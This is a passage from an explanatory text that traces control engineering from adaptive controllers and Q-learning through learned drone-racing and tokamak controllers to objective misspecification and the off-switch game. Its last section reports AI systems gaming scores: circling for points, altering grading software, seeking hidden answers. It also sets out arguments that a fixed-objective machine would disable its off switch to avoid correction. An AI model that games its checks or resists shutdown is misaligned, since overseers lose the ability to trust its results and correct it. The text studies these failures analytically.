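Each adjustment looks sensible, but *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (Annaswamy and Fradkov, 2021) reports that the rule can cause instability, especially if the adjustment lags too far behind the measured error. The parameter can then hunt like the speed of a governed engine.

From the 1960s, researchers looked for adjustment rules that they could prove stable with a Lyapunov function, a quantity that never rises while the system runs. The linear-quadratic regulator's remaining cost is one example, and the energy of a marble rolling in a bowl with friction is another. Because the marble's energy never rises, we can tell without calculating its path that it will stay in the bowl if it starts with too little energy to reach the rim.

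For a simple case, let the plant be

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = a x + u,$$

where the designer doesn't know $a$. The reference model is $dx_m/dt = -x_m + r$, where $r$ is the pilot's command, and the controller uses $u = \theta x + r$. The plant would match the reference model exactly if $\theta$ had the value $\theta^* = -1 - a$. With $e = x - x_m$, the error changes as

$$\frac{de}{dt} = -e + (\theta - \theta^*)\,x.$$

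Now let the parameter follow the rule $d\theta/dt = -e\,x$, and consider the quantity

$$V = e^2 + (\theta - \theta^*)^2.$$

Its rate of change is

$$\frac{dV}{dt} = 2e\big[-e + (\theta-\theta^*)x\big] - 2(\theta-\theta^*)\,e\,x = -2e^2.$$

The designer chose the adjustment rule so that the terms with the unknown $\theta^*$ cancel. $V$ can therefore never rise, whatever $a$ is. This keeps the error and the parameter bounded, and with a bounded command the error eventually goes to zero. Vernade and colleagues note that finding a Lyapunov function is hard for more complicated plants, and that much of the research on adaptive control since the 1990s has been about constructing them.

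Suppose that $a = 1$, so that without control, deviations grow. Let the command be zero and the reference model be at rest, and let $x$ start at 1 and $\theta$ at 0. At first the feedback is too weak, and $x$ grows to 1.41 before it dies away. $V$ falls throughout, from 5 at the start to 3 when $x$ peaks. So the proof allows the error to grow for a time, as long as the parameter improves enough to offset it. That temporary growth may matter a great deal to a pilot.

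### Persistent excitation

In this example, the controller drives $x$ to zero, as guaranteed, even though $\theta$ settles at −2.41 instead of the correct value, −2. Once $x$ is zero, the plant's behaviour no longer depends on $\theta$, so it provides no further information for correcting $\theta$.

If the pilot held a steady command other than zero, $x$ would not go to zero, and any error in $\theta$ would keep producing a mismatch with the reference model until $\theta$ settled at −2. If the designer also didn't know how strongly the plant responds to $u$, the command would have to keep changing, because measurements of a plant at rest determine only the ratio between the two unknown numbers.

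Engineers call this requirement persistent excitation, meaning that the signals must keep varying in enough different ways to reveal all the unknown parameters. Annaswamy and Fradkov report that researchers worked out exact conditions for it. Without persistent excitation, noise can make the parameters drift while the output looks normal, until the loop suddenly stops working properly. But the commands that reveal the most about an aircraft rarely give a smooth flight.

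### The counterexample of Rohrs and colleagues

The stability proof also assumes that the designer has the right form of equation and lacks only the numbers in it. In 1982, Charles Rohrs and colleagues showed what can happen when this is false. Their plant looked to the designer like

$$\frac{dy}{dt} = -y + 2u.$$

Feedback of the form $u = -ky$ can never make this plant unstable, however large the gain $k$ is. But the real plant also contained a second part that responded about 15 times as fast, the kind of detail that engineers often leave out. Maxwell's method then gives the cubic

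$$s^3 + 31s^2 + 259s + 229 + 458k.$$

His condition for stability, $a_2a_1 > a_0$, becomes $31 \times 259 > 229 + 458k$, so $k$ must be below about 17.

A fixed controller with a gain of 5 would be safe here, but an adaptive controller's gain may not stay at 5. In the earlier example, when the command is zero and the reference model is at rest, the rule becomes $d\theta/dt = -x^2$, which can only strengthen the feedback. If a small vibration keeps $x$ from settling at zero, the feedback gets stronger for as long as the vibration lasts. This would be harmless if the plant obeyed the designer's equation, but on the plant of Rohrs and colleagues the gain eventually passes the limit. In one of their simulations, a constant command and a small oscillating disturbance made the gain drift until the loop became unstable.

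The proof is mathematically correct but applies to a different plant, just as Doyle's optimal regulator is optimal for a plant whose gain is exactly 1. The X-15's engineers ran into the same problem in hardware. Shortly before the MH-96 first flew, a damper with a much lower gain made the aircraft's tail vibrate in flight. The engineers added a filter to block the vibration's frequency, but the filter introduced a lag that caused other oscillations, and they had to lower the MH-96's whole range of gains.

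During the 1980s, researchers found ways to protect adaptive controllers against disturbances and fast dynamics of limited size. Some relied on persistently exciting commands, which keep moving the parameters back towards their correct values. Others changed the adjustment rule, for example by stopping adaptation when the error is no larger than the expected noise, or by holding the parameters within a preset bound, as Dydek and colleagues do. These methods no longer guarantee that the error will vanish, only that it will stay in proportion to the disturbance. The designer also has to judge, once again, how large the neglected effects might be.

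The standard proofs also require the designer to know the sign of the plant's response, meaning whether a control input raises or lowers the output. If the assumed sign is wrong, the adjustment rule pushes the parameter in the wrong direction, and $V$ rises. The thermostat whose heater began to cool the room had this problem.

### Actions that steer and inform

The Soviet engineer Alexander Feldbaum studied how to control a plant when its response to the controller's actions is unknown. In his theory of dual control, published from 1960, an action both moves the plant and produces evidence about it, and the best action takes both effects into account. AI researchers call the conflict between controlling the plant and learning about it the trade-off between exploitation and exploration.

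Let the plant be

$$x(t+1) = x(t) + b\,u(t),$$

where $b$ is either +1 or −1, with equal odds, and never changes. The controller sees $x$ exactly, $x$ starts at 4, and the cost is $x(1)^2 + x(2)^2$. Steering is free.

Consider a controller that minimises only the expected cost of the next step. Since $b$ is as likely to be −1 as +1, that cost is

$$\tfrac12(4+u)^2 + \tfrac12(4-u)^2 = 16 + u^2.$$

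The minimum is at $u = 0$, so the controller does nothing. The offset stays at 4 and the controller gains no information, so it does nothing again at the second step. The total penalty is 16 + 16 = 32.

Another controller starts with $u = 1$. The offset becomes 5 if $b$ is +1 and 3 if $b$ is −1, so the cost is 25 or 9, or 17 on average. The new offset reveals the value of $b$, so the controller can then bring the offset to zero by choosing $u = -5$ if it is 5 and $u = 3$ if it is 3. The average total cost is 17, a little over half that of the first controller.

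Decision theorists define the value of a piece of information as the difference between the best expected result with it and without it. If the controller received $b$ after the first step without probing, the total cost would be 16 instead of 32, so this information is worth 16. The probe reveals $b$ but adds 1 to the cost of the first step, so it saves 15 overall. By the same definition, the traffic bulletin about the bridge was worth 10.5 to the driver.

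The calculation also has the same shape. Let $p$ be the probability that $b$ is +1. With one step left, the lowest expected cost is

$$4p(1-p)\,x^2.$$

For an offset of 4, this is 16 when $p$ is one half and zero when $p$ is 0 or 1. The graph bends the opposite way from the driver's graph of utility because it shows a cost, but in both cases information can only help on average. The bulletin did not depend on the driving, whereas this controller has to steer in order to learn. The separation principle fails because the unknown $b$ multiplies the action, so a larger action can reveal more.

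Without noise, the probe can be tiny. A probe of 0.1 reveals $b$ as surely as a probe of 1 and lowers the average cost to 16.01. If a random gust with a variance of 1 moves the plant at each step, however, the average cost of doing nothing is 35. A probe of 1 lowers it only to about 26, because the gust often masks the probe's effect. A probe of 2 lowers it to about 23. A probe of 4 almost always reveals $b$, but it disturbs the plant so much that the average cost is 34.

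Uncertainty can also be a reason to act less strongly. Suppose that $b$ is either 0.5 or 1.5 and that only one step remains. A controller that treats $b$ as its average, 1, would choose $u = -4$, with an average loss of 4. The best action is $u = -3.2$, which reduces the average loss to 3.2. Feldbaum's ideal controller combines this caution with probing, although the two often conflict. The controller that did nothing in the first example was cautious but never probed.

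In principle, Bellman's equation solves such problems if the state includes the controller's beliefs about the unknown parameters, but planning over beliefs is often impractical. Annaswamy and Fradkov describe the right mix of probing and caution as the "grand goal" of adaptive control, but say that most of the field has worked on stability first, estimation second and optimisation last. The usual adaptive controller puts its current estimates into the control law as if they were true. It learns from whatever data its commands produce, and the engineer who chooses those commands does any deliberate probing.

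## From pole balancing to drone racing: controllers learned by trial

Designers of model-reference adaptive controllers supply the form of the plant's equations and the response they want at every moment. *Neuronlike adaptive elements that can solve difficult learning control problems* (Barto, Sutton and Anderson, 1983) describes a controller that was given neither. It had to keep a pole upright on a moving cart, and the only feedback on its performance was a signal that it had failed.

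### Balancing a pole

A hinge joins the bottom of the pole to the cart, which runs along a short track. The controller pushes the cart left or right with a fixed force. A trial ends when the pole falls past a critical angle or the cart hits the end of the track. By then the controller has usually made many pushes, and nothing shows which caused the failure. AI researchers call this the credit-assignment problem.

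The 1983 pole-balancing system had two parts, now usually called an actor and a critic. The actor chose the pushes, and the critic learned to predict failure so that it could judge each push as it happened. Suppose failure counts as a reward of −1, every other step counts as 0, and the discount factor is 0.9. All the critic's predictions start at zero, and each update moves a prediction halfway to its new target. The pole tilts a little (state A), then a lot (state B), then falls. After the fall, the critic's prediction for B drops from 0 to −0.5. The next time the pole goes from A to B, the target for A is 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.45, so the prediction for A drops to −0.225. The critic now gives a negative signal when the pole moves from A to B, even if it doesn't fall, and the actor becomes less likely to repeat the push that caused the move.

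This is a simplified version of the critic's rule. In *Sequential Decision Problems and Neural Networks*, Barto, Sutton and Watkins show that such a rule approximately solves Bellman's equation for the actor's current policy. Bellman's equation averages over all the possible next states, which requires a model. The critic instead uses the state that actually came next, and the averaging happens over many trials.

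In *Training and Tracking in Robotics*, Selfridge, Sutton and Barto tested the same learning system in a simulation. They divided the positions and speeds of the cart and pole into 162 regions, and the system had to learn whether to push left or right in each. There are about 6 × 10⁴⁸ ways to assign a push to every region, far too many to try at random, as Ashby's homeostat did with its settings. The system typically failed about 70 times before it kept the pole up for 10,000 steps, or 3.3 minutes. Unlike the homeostat, the critic could predict a failure before it happened, but it needed dozens of failures to learn to do so.

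The system could also adapt. After an average of 68 failures with a 0.1 kg pole, it needed only 20 more to handle a pole ten times as heavy. But a system that started with the heavy pole needed 86 failures, so training on the lighter pole first did not reduce the total. Practising on longer tracks before a short one helped much more. Learning on a 2-metre track from scratch took more than 250 failures, while a system that first practised on tracks of 4.8, 4 and 3 metres needed 82 altogether.

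In another test, Selfridge and colleagues made the push stronger in one direction than the other, roughly as if the track were tilted. A system trained for one tilt did badly with the opposite tilt. After several switches between the two, it learned a rule that worked for both.

### Q-learning

The pole balancer is an early example of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns a policy from rewards and penalties by trying actions and seeing what follows. A simpler method, Q-learning, comes from Christopher Watkins's doctoral thesis of 1989. It needs no separate actor. The program keeps a table with a number $Q(x,a)$ for each state $x$ and action $a$, which estimates the total discounted reward from taking that action now and acting optimally afterwards. After each step it changes one entry:

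$$Q(x,a) \leftarrow Q(x,a) + \beta\Big[r + \gamma \max_{b} Q(x',b) - Q(x,a)\Big].$$

Here $r$ is the reward it has just received, $x'$ is the new state, $\gamma$ is the discount factor and $\beta$ is the step size.

Suppose that a car is to the right of its lane and the table gives −30 for steering left and −28 for steering right. The table is wrong, because the driver has had some bad luck with gusts. The driver tries steering left anyway and gets a reward of −12. The car is now closer to the centre, where the best entry in the table is −10. With a discount factor of 0.9 and a step size of 0.5, the new evidence is worth

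$$-12 + 0.9 \times (-10) = -21,$$

and the entry for steering left moves halfway from −30 to −21, which is −25.5. Steering left now has the higher value, so the driver will usually choose it. The update involved no estimate of the wind or of how the car responds to the wheel.

The driver discovered the mistake only by trying the action that looked worse. In *Reinforcement Learning is Direct Adaptive Optimal Control*, Sutton, Barto and Williams (1991) report Watkins's proof that the table converges to the correct values with probability one, provided that the program keeps trying every action in every state. They call this condition weak because any method would have to meet it to be sure of solving the problem. The condition is weak mathematically, but an aircraft can't meet it. The proof also doesn't cover how long learning takes or what happens in the meantime.

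The proof also requires a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, and step sizes that shrink, but not too fast. Steps of 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on work because their sum is infinite while the sum of their squares is finite. With a fixed step of 0.5, the entries would keep fluctuating with every gust.

The proof covers a table with a separate entry for each state and action. A table with 162 regions and two actions is small, but one for a flying drone would be impossibly large, so programs use a neural network that estimates the values from a limited number of adjustable weights. In 1991, Sutton and colleagues wrote that nobody knew whether the guarantee extended to these approximations. In 2026, Vernade and colleagues reported that such updates are known to diverge with some nonlinear approximations. Some methods have better guarantees, but the commonly used ones still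 don't.

### Direct and indirect methods

Control engineers distinguish two ways of controlling an unknown system. An indirect method fits a model to measurements and calculates a control law from the model. A direct method adjusts the control law, or values that determine it, without first fitting a model. Q-learning is a direct method, and Sutton and colleagues used this to argue that reinforcement learning belongs to control theory as a direct form of adaptive optimal control.

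Most adaptive controllers, including the X-15's, make a plant follow a reference. But finding a good reference can be the hardest part of a problem. A designer who wants a robot to walk on two legs may not know how each limb should move, but can easily specify that the robot should go forward, keep its balance and not damage itself. A process engineer wants a high yield or low energy use, and can't always split this goal into planning a trajectory and then following it.

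Researchers already had indirect methods for such problems, but these recalculated the optimal controls from the latest model at every step. This takes little computation for a linear plant, so the choice between direct and indirect methods matters little there, but it can take a great deal for a nonlinear one. Q-learning changes only one entry per step. The argument for the direct approach in 1991 was therefore mainly that it saved computation, although it needed more experience.

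The table contains some information about the plant, but it is mixed with information about the rewards. If the rewards change, a program with a separate model can recalculate its policy, while a Q-learner has to unlearn its old values. The distinction between model-based and model-free programs is also somewhat blurred in practice. Sutton's Dyna architecture learns a model as well, and applies the same update to real experience and to experience that the model generates. Many modern "model-free" programs store past transitions and reuse them, and Vernade and colleagues note that one can view such a store as a model of the plant. Programs trained in a simulator depend on a model more obviously, since the simulator is itself a model that somebody had to write.

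### Recht's case for fitting a model

By 2018, programs trained by reinforcement learning had beaten the best human Go players, and interest in applying the same methods to physical systems was growing. In *A Tour of Reinforcement Learning*, Recht (2018) tested these methods on linear-quadratic problems, where the best controller is known. He reasoned that a complicated method that fails on a simple problem probably has a flaw.

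He expected models to make better use of data. In a plant with ten state variables, each step shows how all ten have changed, which gives ten equations for fitting a model. The same step gives Q-learning only one equation, the one for its total value.

The first test was to push an object to a target position and stop it there without using much force. A model fitted to one run of ten random pushes was accurate to three digits, and the controller calculated from it was almost optimal. One method that estimated values did equally well. Policy gradient, which adjusts a randomised policy in whichever direction seems to raise the reward, needed thousands of times as many samples.

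The second test was a simplified data centre with three heat sources. Without cooling, each source moved 1% further from its target temperature at every step, but the controller was penalised heavily for cooling. Acting as if the fitted model were true often failed here. For a single source, the true growth factor is 1.01, so a stable controller must remove more than 1% of the deviation per step. If the factor estimated from the data is 0.95, the deviation seems to shrink by itself, and the optimal controller for that model removes only 0.9%, so the temperature slowly drifts from its target. Recht got much better results by also estimating the model's likely error and designing a controller that was stable for every system within that error. The model-free methods did worse than both of these approaches, even with far more data.

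Recht also looked at the simulated walking robots used as benchmarks. With two colleagues, he tried a crude method that changes a policy at random and moves it in the directions that score better. The policy was linear, like the driver's fixed gain, yet the results matched the best published ones on every task. Some of the gaits were peculiar, and training on the humanoid robot was slow in almost a quarter of the runs. Recht concluded that the benchmarks were easier than people had thought, and that they seemed to reward exploiting the simulator's approximations more than walking sensibly. He thought machine learning for continuous control seemed better suited to fitting models than to controlling plants directly.

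The test favoured models, because both the plants and the model he fitted were linear, but its finding about data still holds for problems like these. Data has since become easier to obtain, however. A controller that needs thousands of times as many samples is useless if each sample requires a flight, but not if a computer can simulate years of flying in an afternoon. The difficulty is then making the simulator close enough to reality, and the best-known test of that has been drone racing.

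### Racing three champions

In drone racing, pilots steer small four-rotor aircraft through a series of gates while watching video from an onboard camera. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes an autonomous drone called Swift that raced three human champions. Each race was three laps of a 75-metre track with seven gates. The pilots had a week to practise.

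Much of Swift is conventional engineering. One program estimates the drone's motion from camera images and inertial sensors, and a neural network finds the corners of the gates in the images. A Kalman filter combines the two to estimate the drone's state. A small neural network then turns this estimate into commands for total thrust and rates of rotation, the same commands that the human pilots give. Only this last network was trained by reinforcement learning, in a simulator.

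Swift's reward had two parts, one for progress towards the next gate and one for keeping that gate in the camera's view. The designers wrote the second part by hand because they knew that seeing the gate makes the position estimate more accurate. An LQG regulator never acts to improve its estimate, because in the problems it solves, control actions don't affect the estimate's accuracy.

A policy trained only in the simulator flew badly in reality. The team therefore flew the drone around the real track, recorded where the simulator's predictions of motion and sensing went wrong, fitted statistical models to these errors, and added them to the simulator. They then used reinforcement learning to train the policy further in the improved simulator. Fitting models to the errors is close to the job that Recht had recommended for machine learning.

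Swift won 5 of 9 races against Alex Vanover, 4 of 7 against Thomas Bitmatta and 6 of 9 against Marvin Schaepper. It had the fastest race time, by half a second. Of its ten defeats, four came from collisions with the opponent, four from collisions with a gate, and two from being slower. If Swift had an even chance in each race, it would win at least 15 of 25 about one time in five, so the results put it at the champions' level but not clearly above it.

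Some of Swift's advantages did not come from its policy. It reacted in about 40 milliseconds, compared with 220 for expert pilots, and a drone flying at 100 km/h travels five metres in those extra 180 milliseconds. Swift also had inertial sensors, while the pilots on the ground could not feel the drone's acceleration. However, the pilots' cameras delivered four times as many images per second as Swift's. Swift gained most of its time at the start and in tight turns. Kaufmann and colleagues hypothesise that it optimised over a longer period than the pilots, who plan about one gate ahead.

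The human pilots handled the unexpected better. They could carry on after a crash if the drone still flew, and they coped with changes in lighting that could make Swift's vision fail. They also slowed down when they had a clear lead. Swift's objective was to finish quickly rather than to beat its opponent, and it had no information about its opponent, so it took the same risks whether it was ahead or behind.

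That gap has narrowed. Delft University of Technology reported in April 2025 that its autonomous drone had beaten human champions in a tournament in Abu Dhabi. The drone used a single forward-facing camera and a neural network that sent commands directly to the motors.

### The same track, three controllers

The races don't show whether a designed controller could have done as well. *Reaching the Limit in Autonomous Racing* (Song, Romero and colleagues, 2023) compared a learned policy with two designed controllers on one track. Both designed controllers use model predictive control, in which the controller plans a short way ahead with a model, carries out the first step, and plans again from the new state.

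All three designs used the same simple model of the drone. The first, trajectory tracking, takes hours to calculate the fastest possible path for the model before the flight, then follows it. The second, contouring control, starts with a rougher path and balances progress along it against distance from it. The third, the learned policy, is trained with a reward for progress through the gates and has no path to follow. The table gives the average lap time and the percentage of successful runs. The simulated tests used 50 random starting positions.

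| Tested on | Trajectory tracking | Contouring control | Learned policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model | 4.92 s, 44% | 5.03 s, 76% | 5.14 s, 100% |
| More realistic model | 0% | 5.34 s, 20% | 5.26 s, 100% |
| Real drone | 0% | 5.54 s, 50% | 5.35 s, 85% |

Trajectory tracking was the fastest method on the simple model when it worked, but even there it failed more than half the time, because the tests included delays and random changes in thrust and drag. The fastest path always uses all the available thrust, so a drone that falls behind has none left to catch up. The real drone crashed just after take-off when it used this method. Doyle's optimal regulator also had little margin for error, in its case for errors in the model.

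Engineers can make the designed controllers safer by making them slower. When earlier researchers limited the thrust used for planning, their tracking controller finished every real-world run, with a lap time of 6.12 seconds. A carefully tuned contouring controller took 5.8 seconds. The learned policy was faster than both but failed in 15% of its real flights, so someone might still choose the slower tracking controller if protecting the drone mattered more than winning the race.

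Song and colleagues then tested whether the learned policy did better because reinforcement learning is a better optimiser or because the policy had a better objective. They concluded that reinforcement learning did better because "it optimizes a better objective". When they used it to minimise exactly the same tracking error as the predictive controller, it did slightly worse, and both controllers failed on the realistic model. They also trained two policies with the same algorithm, one to follow the fastest path and one to make progress through the gates, with no variation in the simulator. On the realistic model, the path-following policy failed and the gate-progress policy passed every gate.

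This experiment is convincing because it changes one thing at a time. After a gust blows a drone off course, there may be a better way through the gate than the old path, but a tracking controller still steers back to the old path. The policy trained on progress also flew closer to the middle of the gates, which left more room for error.

But the result counts only against dividing the task into a path and a controller that follows it. It doesn't count against optimal control as a theory, because Bellman's equation applies just as well when the objective is progress through gates. Designers introduce the path because they can't solve that problem directly in real time, and reinforcement learning finds an approximate solution beforehand. In this sense the result supports the 1991 argument that, for some tasks, planning a reference and then tracking it is the wrong way to divide the work.

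### Shaping a plasma

A tokamak is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma hot enough for nuclear fusion. Stretching the plasma vertically improves its performance but makes its position unstable, so the magnets need fast feedback. The usual controller has separate loops for the plasma's current, position and shape, and engineers must redo much of the design work for each new shape.

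Degrave and colleagues (2022), in *Magnetic control of tokamak plasmas through deep reinforcement learning*, replaced these loops with a single neural network on the TCV tokamak in Lausanne. The network set the voltages of 19 magnetic coils 10,000 times a second. It learned in a simulator, from rewards for keeping the plasma close to the desired shape and current, and then ran on the real machine without further training. It held plasma in several configurations, including two separate plasmas in the vessel at once. Their explanation resembles the one for the drones, in that the designers specified the result they wanted and training produced the coordinated voltages. The critic could be large and slow because only the much smaller actor had to run on the machine.

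Tracey and colleagues (2023) report in *Towards Practical Reinforcement Learning for Tokamak Magnetic Control* that the first version left lasting errors in the plasma's current, much like those of Watt's governor. Their changes reduced this error, improved the accuracy of the plasma's shape by up to 65% in simulation, and cut the time needed to learn a new task by at least two thirds. In October 2025 Google DeepMind announced that it would work with Commonwealth Fusion Systems on SPARC, a much more powerful tokamak then under construction.

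### Certificates and benchmarks

These results come without a proof of stability, which a control engineer might ask for. Vernade and colleagues trace this to a difference in research cultures. Control theory developed around physical plants, where failure is expensive, and a valuable contribution usually comes with a certificate, a mathematical guarantee of safety or stability. Researchers in reinforcement learning began with simulators, where a program can fail a million times without damaging anything, and they judge a method by its score on standard benchmarks. Many of them also accept what Sutton calls the bitter lesson, that general methods with a lot of computation eventually beat methods that rely on human knowledge of the problem.

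Certificates and benchmarks can both mislead. The certificates of early adaptive control were correct for the designer's equations, but Rohrs and colleagues made such controllers unstable by adding fast dynamics that the equations left out. In the walking benchmarks, peculiar gaits scored well because they suited the simulator. Unlike a certificate, which covers every case within its assumptions, a benchmark covers only the cases somebody ran, but it can include effects that nobody knows how to write as an assumption. Flights of the real drone, for example, included the effects of battery voltage and turbulence without anyone having to describe them.

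Vernade and colleagues see the two cultures converging, and they describe an experiment that combines methods from both. In about 200,000 steps of practice, an actor-critic program learned to run the Half-Cheetah, a simulated two-legged robot with six joints that has to run as far as it can. The researchers then fixed the program's policy. After another 200,000 steps they halved the damping in all the joints, which made them resist motion less, and the robot's performance fell sharply.

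The policy had learned which torques to apply, and the same torques now moved the joints too far. But the right way to run had hardly changed, so in a second version the policy chose a target angle for each joint, and a simple low-level controller turned the angle into a torque. With fixed gains, this helped only a little. In the third version, an adaptive controller adjusted those gains, using a reference model fitted to the joints' behaviour before the change. This restored most of the original behaviour, and the policy could run the robot again.

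Suppose friction originally slowed a single joint with a coefficient of 0.4, and oiling reduces this to 0.2. If the controller adds a torque of −0.2 times the joint's speed, the total coefficient returns to 0.4, and the policy is again controlling the plant it trained on. The adaptive controller found such a correction from its prediction errors, without being told what had changed.

The experiment shows that the two methods can complement each other, but the low-level controller was well placed to undo the change in damping. The researchers let it adjust only the gain on joint speed, which is the right one for such a change. They also compared the combination with policies trained at a single level of damping, and not with the obvious alternative, a policy trained at many levels. The robot's feet hit the ground in ways that no linear reference model can reproduce, so the researchers compared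 predictions only one step ahead and limited how far the gain could move. They state that the usual guarantees no longer hold with these changes, so the combination has no certificate.

### Training on many plants

In the rival method, domain randomization, the designer changes the simulator from one trial to the next, for example by varying the drag or the strength of the motors, so that one policy has to do well in every version. The pole balancer that learned to cope with both tilts had done this on a small scale.

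The driver who looks once a second shows how such training can produce a safety margin. With exact measurements and normal steering, the best gain was 0.618, and the loop stayed stable until the steering responded 3.24 times as sharply as expected. If the steering in training is equally likely to be normal or three times as sharp, the gain with the lowest average cost is about 0.40. With that gain, the cost in the normal car is 12% above the minimum, but the loop stays stable until the steering is about five times as sharp as normal. Lee calls this kind of exchange a tradeoff between robustness and precision.

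Randomized training is also a practical version of the Bayesian reply to Doyle. The designer assigns probabilities to different plants, and training adjusts the policy to maximise the expected reward over all of them, which removes the need to plan over beliefs. A policy with a memory could identify its plant from the first few seconds and adjust. Swift's control network has no such memory, so it can only choose commands that work reasonably well across the range of plants.

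The margin covers only what the designer varied in training. Suppose the driver with the new gain of 0.40 gets each measurement one step (a second) late, which never happened in training. In the sharp car the effective gain is 3 × 0.40 = 1.2. This is safe with fresh measurements, but with a one-step delay the limit is 1, so the car swings further and further even though the policy had trained on this steering. A classical phase margin would have covered some delay.

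Short trials can also hide instability. In Doyle's plant with a gain 2% too high, a deviation doubles only every 16 seconds. In a five-second trial, about the length of a lap, it would grow by a quarter, which might barely affect the score. Vernade and colleagues point out that the usual objective doesn't include stability or safety limits unless the designer puts them into the rewards, and that even then a program may violate them while it learns.

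Even a perfect record in varied simulations is limited evidence that a controller will be reliable in the real world. Fifty successes in fifty independent trials are compatible with a true failure rate of almost 6% under the simulated conditions, and the real-world rate may be higher. Song and colleagues' learned policy succeeded in all 50 runs on the realistic model but failed in 15% of its flights on the real drone.

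Engineers can still measure a margin for a learned policy. They can multiply its commands by 1.1, then by 1.2, or delay its measurements a little more each time, until the simulated drone misses a gate. This would follow Doyle's advice to test every design, and it would catch the driver's problem with late measurements. But the measured margin holds only for the starting points and disturbances tested, whereas the guarantee for a linear-quadratic regulator covers every starting point.

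## The off-switch game: acting on an uncertain objective

Every controller described so far has an objective that somebody chose, and engineers rarely choose well at the first attempt. Hespanha notes in *LQR/LQG Optimal Control* that the rule of thumb that sets each weight from the largest acceptable size of a variable is often only the start of a trial-and-error procedure. An engineer picks weights, calculates the optimal controller, watches it run, and changes the weights if the behaviour looks wrong.

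### Tuning the cost

Tuning is itself a feedback loop, in which the engineer measures the behaviour of the whole system and changes the weights in response. *Tuning of multivariable model predictive controllers through expert bandit feedback* (2020) describes it as a loop with a human in it, running on a different time scale from the controller's. The regulator may correct the plant hundreds of times a second, while the engineer changes the weights once a day. The set point of this outer loop is the engineer's idea of good behaviour, which usually nobody has written down in full, and the written cost function is only a means of getting that behaviour.

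With one weight on offsets and one on steering, it is obvious which to raise if the car responds too slowly, but real objectives can be much harder to adjust. Barron and Zhang (2025) write in *Interpreting and Improving Optimal Control Problems with Directional Corrections* that a robot's objective may add up dozens or even hundreds of terms. A robot may slow down one second into its plan because of a penalty on sideways movement five seconds later. Engineers often blame whichever term has the largest value, which can mislead them. Barron and Zhang's method starts from an expert's complaint, such as "the robot should move slower", and calculates which terms push the plan in that direction and which push against it.

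Changing the weights can also fail to have the intended effect. *Real-Time Model Predictive Control Algorithms for Autonomous Spacecraft Guidance* (2026) varied the weights from a thousand to one in favour of saving fuel to a thousand to one in favour of precision. Fuel use nearly doubled, but the spacecraft followed its path no more accurately, because a separate feedback correction was already removing most of the error. The right weights also depend on the plant. *Adapt and Stabilize, Then Learn and Optimize* (2025) points out that an engineer who knew an actuator was damaged would raise the penalty for using it, even though what they wanted from the aircraft had not changed.

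Computers now do some of the tuning. Stenger, Brunzema and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning*, review 110 studies in which a program tuned real hardware by trying settings, measuring a score, and using a statistical model to pick the next settings. But somebody still has to choose the score. In their example, a 30-second test of a cart balancing a pole is scored by a formula that combines the cart's errors with its effort, and they call that formula a design choice.

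This works because the engineer is outside the inner loop and can stop the device. None of a regulator's actions can affect the engineer or the power switch, so a bad set of weights usually leads to nothing worse than a failed test.

### The standard model and its critics

Russell's essay *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* uses the term "standard model" for building machines that optimise an objective people supply. AI shares this model with control theory, operations research, statistics and economics, and Russell calls it a pillar of twentieth-century technology. He thinks it is unworkable as a basis for further progress, because people have very little chance of specifying an objective completely and correctly outside a laboratory or a simulated chessboard. Wiener had similarly warned in 1960 that if people can't effectively interfere with a machine once it is running,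 they need to make certain beforehand that its purpose is the one "which we really desire".

The boat-racing game CoastRunners shows how an objective can go wrong. Most people understand the aim as finishing the race quickly, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions* describes how OpenAI researchers trained a program on the score, assuming it would reflect the informal goal of finishing. The best policy was to go round in circles, hitting the same targets again and again (Google DeepMind, 2020).

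The program was optimising correctly. Suppose circling earns one point a second and the discount factor is 0.99 per second. Circling forever is then worth 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 points, so it beats any route to the finish worth less than 100. If the boat instead earned reward for progress and lost it when it turned back, a full circle would earn nothing, which would close this loophole. The racing drone Swift was trained with a reward of this kind.

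Current AI models also look for such loopholes. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of long engineering tasks, counted a trial as an exploit attempt if the model's commands showed it pursuing the score without doing the intended work. Some models tried to alter the grading software or recover hidden answers, and others exploited gaps between the task and its checks. Exploit attempts occurred in 38 of 2,912 trials (1.3%) across fourteen models, and in 5.3% of trials for the model with the highest rate. No attempt to tamper with the grading software raised a score. The researchers set the score to zero in the eight cases where an exploit attempt had earned credit.

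The rate seems to depend heavily on how difficult the task is. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) gave models programming problems in an environment where the answer could not leak. Nearly every model tried to find the answer anyway, mostly on the hardest problems, for example by searching the project's history for the official fix. Gui argues that the models learned this shortcut in training environments where answers did leak. That is plausible, but we can't tell from the attempts alone where the behavior came from.

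In these cases people noticed the fault and could correct it. Russell's deeper worry is that a sufficiently capable machine with a fixed objective would try to prevent the correction. It wouldn't need a survival instinct to do so. Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that self-preservation is useful for almost any goal, and Russell illustrates this with a robot that can't fetch the coffee if it's dead. If the machine did prevent correction, the outer loop of tuning would fail, because the engineer could no longer change the weights or cut the power.

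### Acting, switching off or asking

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) turned this argument into a small decision problem. A machine can act immediately without human oversight, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait, so that a human can switch it off. The machine's objective is to benefit the human, but it isn't certain what the human wants.

Suppose that the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4, and that the human knows which.

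| Machine's choice | If the action is good (0.6) | If the action is bad (0.4) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | +10 | −10 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | +10 | 0 | 6 |

Letting the human decide is worth 4 more than acting, because the human prevents an expected loss of 0.4 × 10. This difference is the value of the information in the human's decision, like that of the traffic bulletin to the driver. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if the human always chooses correctly, letting the human decide is never worse than the other two options, and is strictly better whenever the machine thinks the action could be either good or bad.

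Suppose instead that a machine has a fixed objective that values the action at exactly 2, the average of the same possibilities. If it predicts that the human will press the switch 40% of the time, it values waiting at 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, so it disables the switch and acts. Both machines assign the same value to acting, but the one with a fixed objective treats the switch as an obstacle, like a random power cut. Replacing an uncertain reward with its average is harmless only if the machine can't learn more about the reward. Here it can, because the human pressing the switch is evidence about the reward.

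### When the human makes mistakes

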